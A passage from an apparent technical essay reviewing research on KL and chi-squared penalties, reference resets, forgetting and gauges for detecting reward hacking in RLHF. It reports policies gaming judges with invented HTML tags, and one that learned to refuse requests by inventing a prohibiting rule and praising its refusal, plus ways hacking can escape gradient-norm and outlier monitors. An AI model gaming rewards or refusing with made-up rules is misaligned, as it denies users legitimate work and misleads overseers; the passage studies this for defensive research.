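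The proxy gain P can't exceed √χ² either. With r = 0.8, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at its χ². The bound therefore depends on how efficiently the policy gains proxy reward as well as on how far it has moved. It also rules out the construction of Kwa and colleagues whenever the proxy's variance is finite, because a small χ² then allows only a small gain in proxy reward.

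For long responses, however, χ² makes the problem of harmless drift much worse. KL adds up over tokens, whereas 1 + χ² multiplies if the changes at different tokens are independent, so the drift in the last row of the table has by far the largest value. A penalty on the χ² of whole responses would punish a slight change in wording far more than an exploit. χ² would also be nearly impossible to estimate, because extremely rare responses dominate the average.

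Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties in an RLHF experiment, with a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without a penalty reduced the gold reward from the initial policy's 16.37 to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median gold reward over five random seeds was 16.81 for KL (standard deviation 0.27) and 16.94 for χ² (standard deviation 0.07). The χ² penalty gave more consistent results, but its advantage in gold reward was small compared with the effect of using either penalty.

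The other experiments, on control problems such as traffic and insulin dosing, also varied what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation and averages over time, much like a per-token KL. The alternative compares how often the policies reach each situation. In the insulin task, training with the usual penalty did not improve on the initial policy with either KL or χ². Comparing situations and actions together reduced the loss by about a third with both, so most of that gain came from changing what was compared rather than from the choice of divergence.

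A penalty of either kind needs a good reference policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the best of these divergences to constrain policies in similar tasks with weak reference policies. Correcting the proxy reward with new preference data worked better. The correction method had an advantage because the constrained policies received no new data, but staying close to a poor policy is clearly of limited use.

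### The same KL with different gold rewards

Policies at equal KL can differ in quality even when they share the same initial policy, algorithm and reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models on 278,496 pairs of summaries it had labeled.

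One experiment compared a fixed KL penalty with one whose reference policy was reset every 200 steps. At comparable KL from the initial policy, the smallest Pythia model reached a higher gold reward in the runs with resets than in the runs with any fixed penalty weight. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed penalty | Penalty with resets |
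|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

According to the β/i rule, five stages with a weight of 0.3 should lead to the same optimum as a fixed weight of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, two such runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Lowering the weight to β/i at each stage while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed weight, but not as well as resets. Resets and a fixed weight therefore produced different policies despite sharing a theoretical optimum, and neither equal KL nor equal proxy reward implied equal gold reward.

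Ackermann and colleagues propose an explanation based on the shape of the proxy reward around the final policy. At a sharp maximum, slightly different responses get very different proxy scores. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, many of those scores must be wrong. Flat maxima are therefore safer, and a small gradient suggests flatness.

Their measurements fit this account. After each reset, the gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) spiked, then fell once the proxy reward stabilized. As it fell, random changes to the weights reduced the reward less, and the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences on the policy's current responses more accurately. Longer stages gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward but took more compute. The proof behind the argument is less convincing for language models because it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed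 noise.

Resets did not have this advantage on every task. On a set of general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1-Nano, resets beat a fixed penalty only for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models (17.4% against 16.9%). For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, they did worse (49.2% against 52.8%).

### When a KL penalty prevents hacking

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar reward hacking at KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If KL measured optimization reliably, a strong enough penalty should keep a policy from exploiting the proxy. The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored each response from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, provided the gold scores.

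The sweep by Liu, Yu and colleagues agrees with the finding of Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty does not improve the gold reward. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues report no KL values, so the runs may have reached quite different KLs, and it is unclear whether hacking started at the same KL in each. The sweep also covered only one judge and one policy.

The same study shows that even the gold score can be misleading. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, rapidly so after 700 to 1,000 steps. One policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal, and the gold judge gave such responses high scores. The policy also scored about 90% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge. On a plot of gold reward against KL, this run would have looked like a success.

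In other experiments, a KL penalty clearly helped. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with answers graded either by a judge model that knew the correct answer or by a rule. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows the true accuracy after training, averaged over three runs for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The last column shows their own method, gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared gradient norm instead of KL.

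| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy learned to exploit the judge so thoroughly that it solved almost no problems. Hacked responses contained extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented this collapse. With the rule-based reward, which is harder to exploit, the same penalty made little difference for the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty weight for these experiments, so a different weight might have worked better.

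Studies disagree partly because they compare different checkpoints. A penalty that acts like early stopping will look very useful at the end of a run that would otherwise have collapsed, but useless when studies compare the best checkpoints. This does not explain all of the disagreement, however. In the experiments on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still raised the 3-billion-parameter model's result from 44.2% to 52.8%.

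The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the type of prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare each with a policy trained on their own reward model. On prompts about harmlessness, the penalty made their policy win much less often against the standard one for all four language models they tested. For Llama2-7B, their policy's win rate fell from 63.6% to 34.9%. On prompts about helpfulness, the penalty improved the standard policy for two of the models and made it worse for the other two. For Llama3-8B, their policy's win rate rose from 40.5% to 63.1%. The same constraint can evidently preserve cautious behavior from the initial policy and also prevent better answers.

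### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Policy changes that add KL without increasing the reward may still damage skills that the training task does not test. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that KL from the initial policy predicted how much a model forgot, even though they measured KL only on the new task. In a small image-classification problem, the results of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the relationship had an R² of 0.96.

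The algorithm seemed to matter only through the policy it produced. Reinforcement learning usually forgot less because it tends to find solutions with a low KL. But supervised fine-tuning forgot even less when the researchers constructed its training data so that it would learn the solution with the lowest KL.

The relationship is weaker in more realistic language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated KL from 100 examples per evaluation and compared it with the drop in performance on other tasks. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variance in the drop. A larger KL did not always mean more forgetting, although reinforcement learning again had lower KL and smaller drops than supervised fine-tuning.

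*Retaining by Doing* puts the initial policy first in its KL and reports that Shenfeld and colleagues did the same. KL in this direction rises sharply when training makes the initial policy's responses much less likely. The overoptimization laws put the trained policy first, so a result about forgetting does not automatically apply to their KL.

### Other gauges of hacking

Monitoring the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute, because training computes the gradient anyway. In the judge experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the norm rose as hacking began and true accuracy fell. But it also spikes after a reference reset, and with pass/fail rewards it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, whether or not the answers are sound. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a proxy could also have flat maxima where the policy is hacking it. The gradient norm would then be low despite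 the hacking, and regularizing the gradient could even encourage it.

Miao and colleagues instead measure distance inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Training favors vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information about the response. Harmless changes in wording should therefore have little effect on the vector, even if they add many nats of KL.

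To find unusual responses, they first compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors for responses from the initial policy. The distance of a new response with vector s is

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. It works like a number of standard deviations, but takes into account that the vectors vary more in some directions than in others. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, and one can calculate how unlikely each distance is. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than, say, 1% of the time. Their gauge, the Mahalanobis outlier probability, is the share of the policy's responses that they flag. For the initial policy it should be about 1%, and a rise during training suggests hacking.

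Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to those of the initial policy. Penalizing distance from the initial policy's responses also compared well with a KL penalty. For Llama2-7B with InfoRM as the reward model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the distance penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts and the one trained with the KL penalty on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the gap was smaller, at 30% to 24%.

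The gauge can be used in fewer runs than KL. Miao and colleagues did not see the same outlier pattern in standard reward models, so a team would have to train its reward model the way they did, and a run with a purely rule-based reward has no reward model. The distance also depends on what the reward model has learned to represent. If it encodes an exploit the same way as a good answer, the exploit will not show up as an outlier, however common it becomes.
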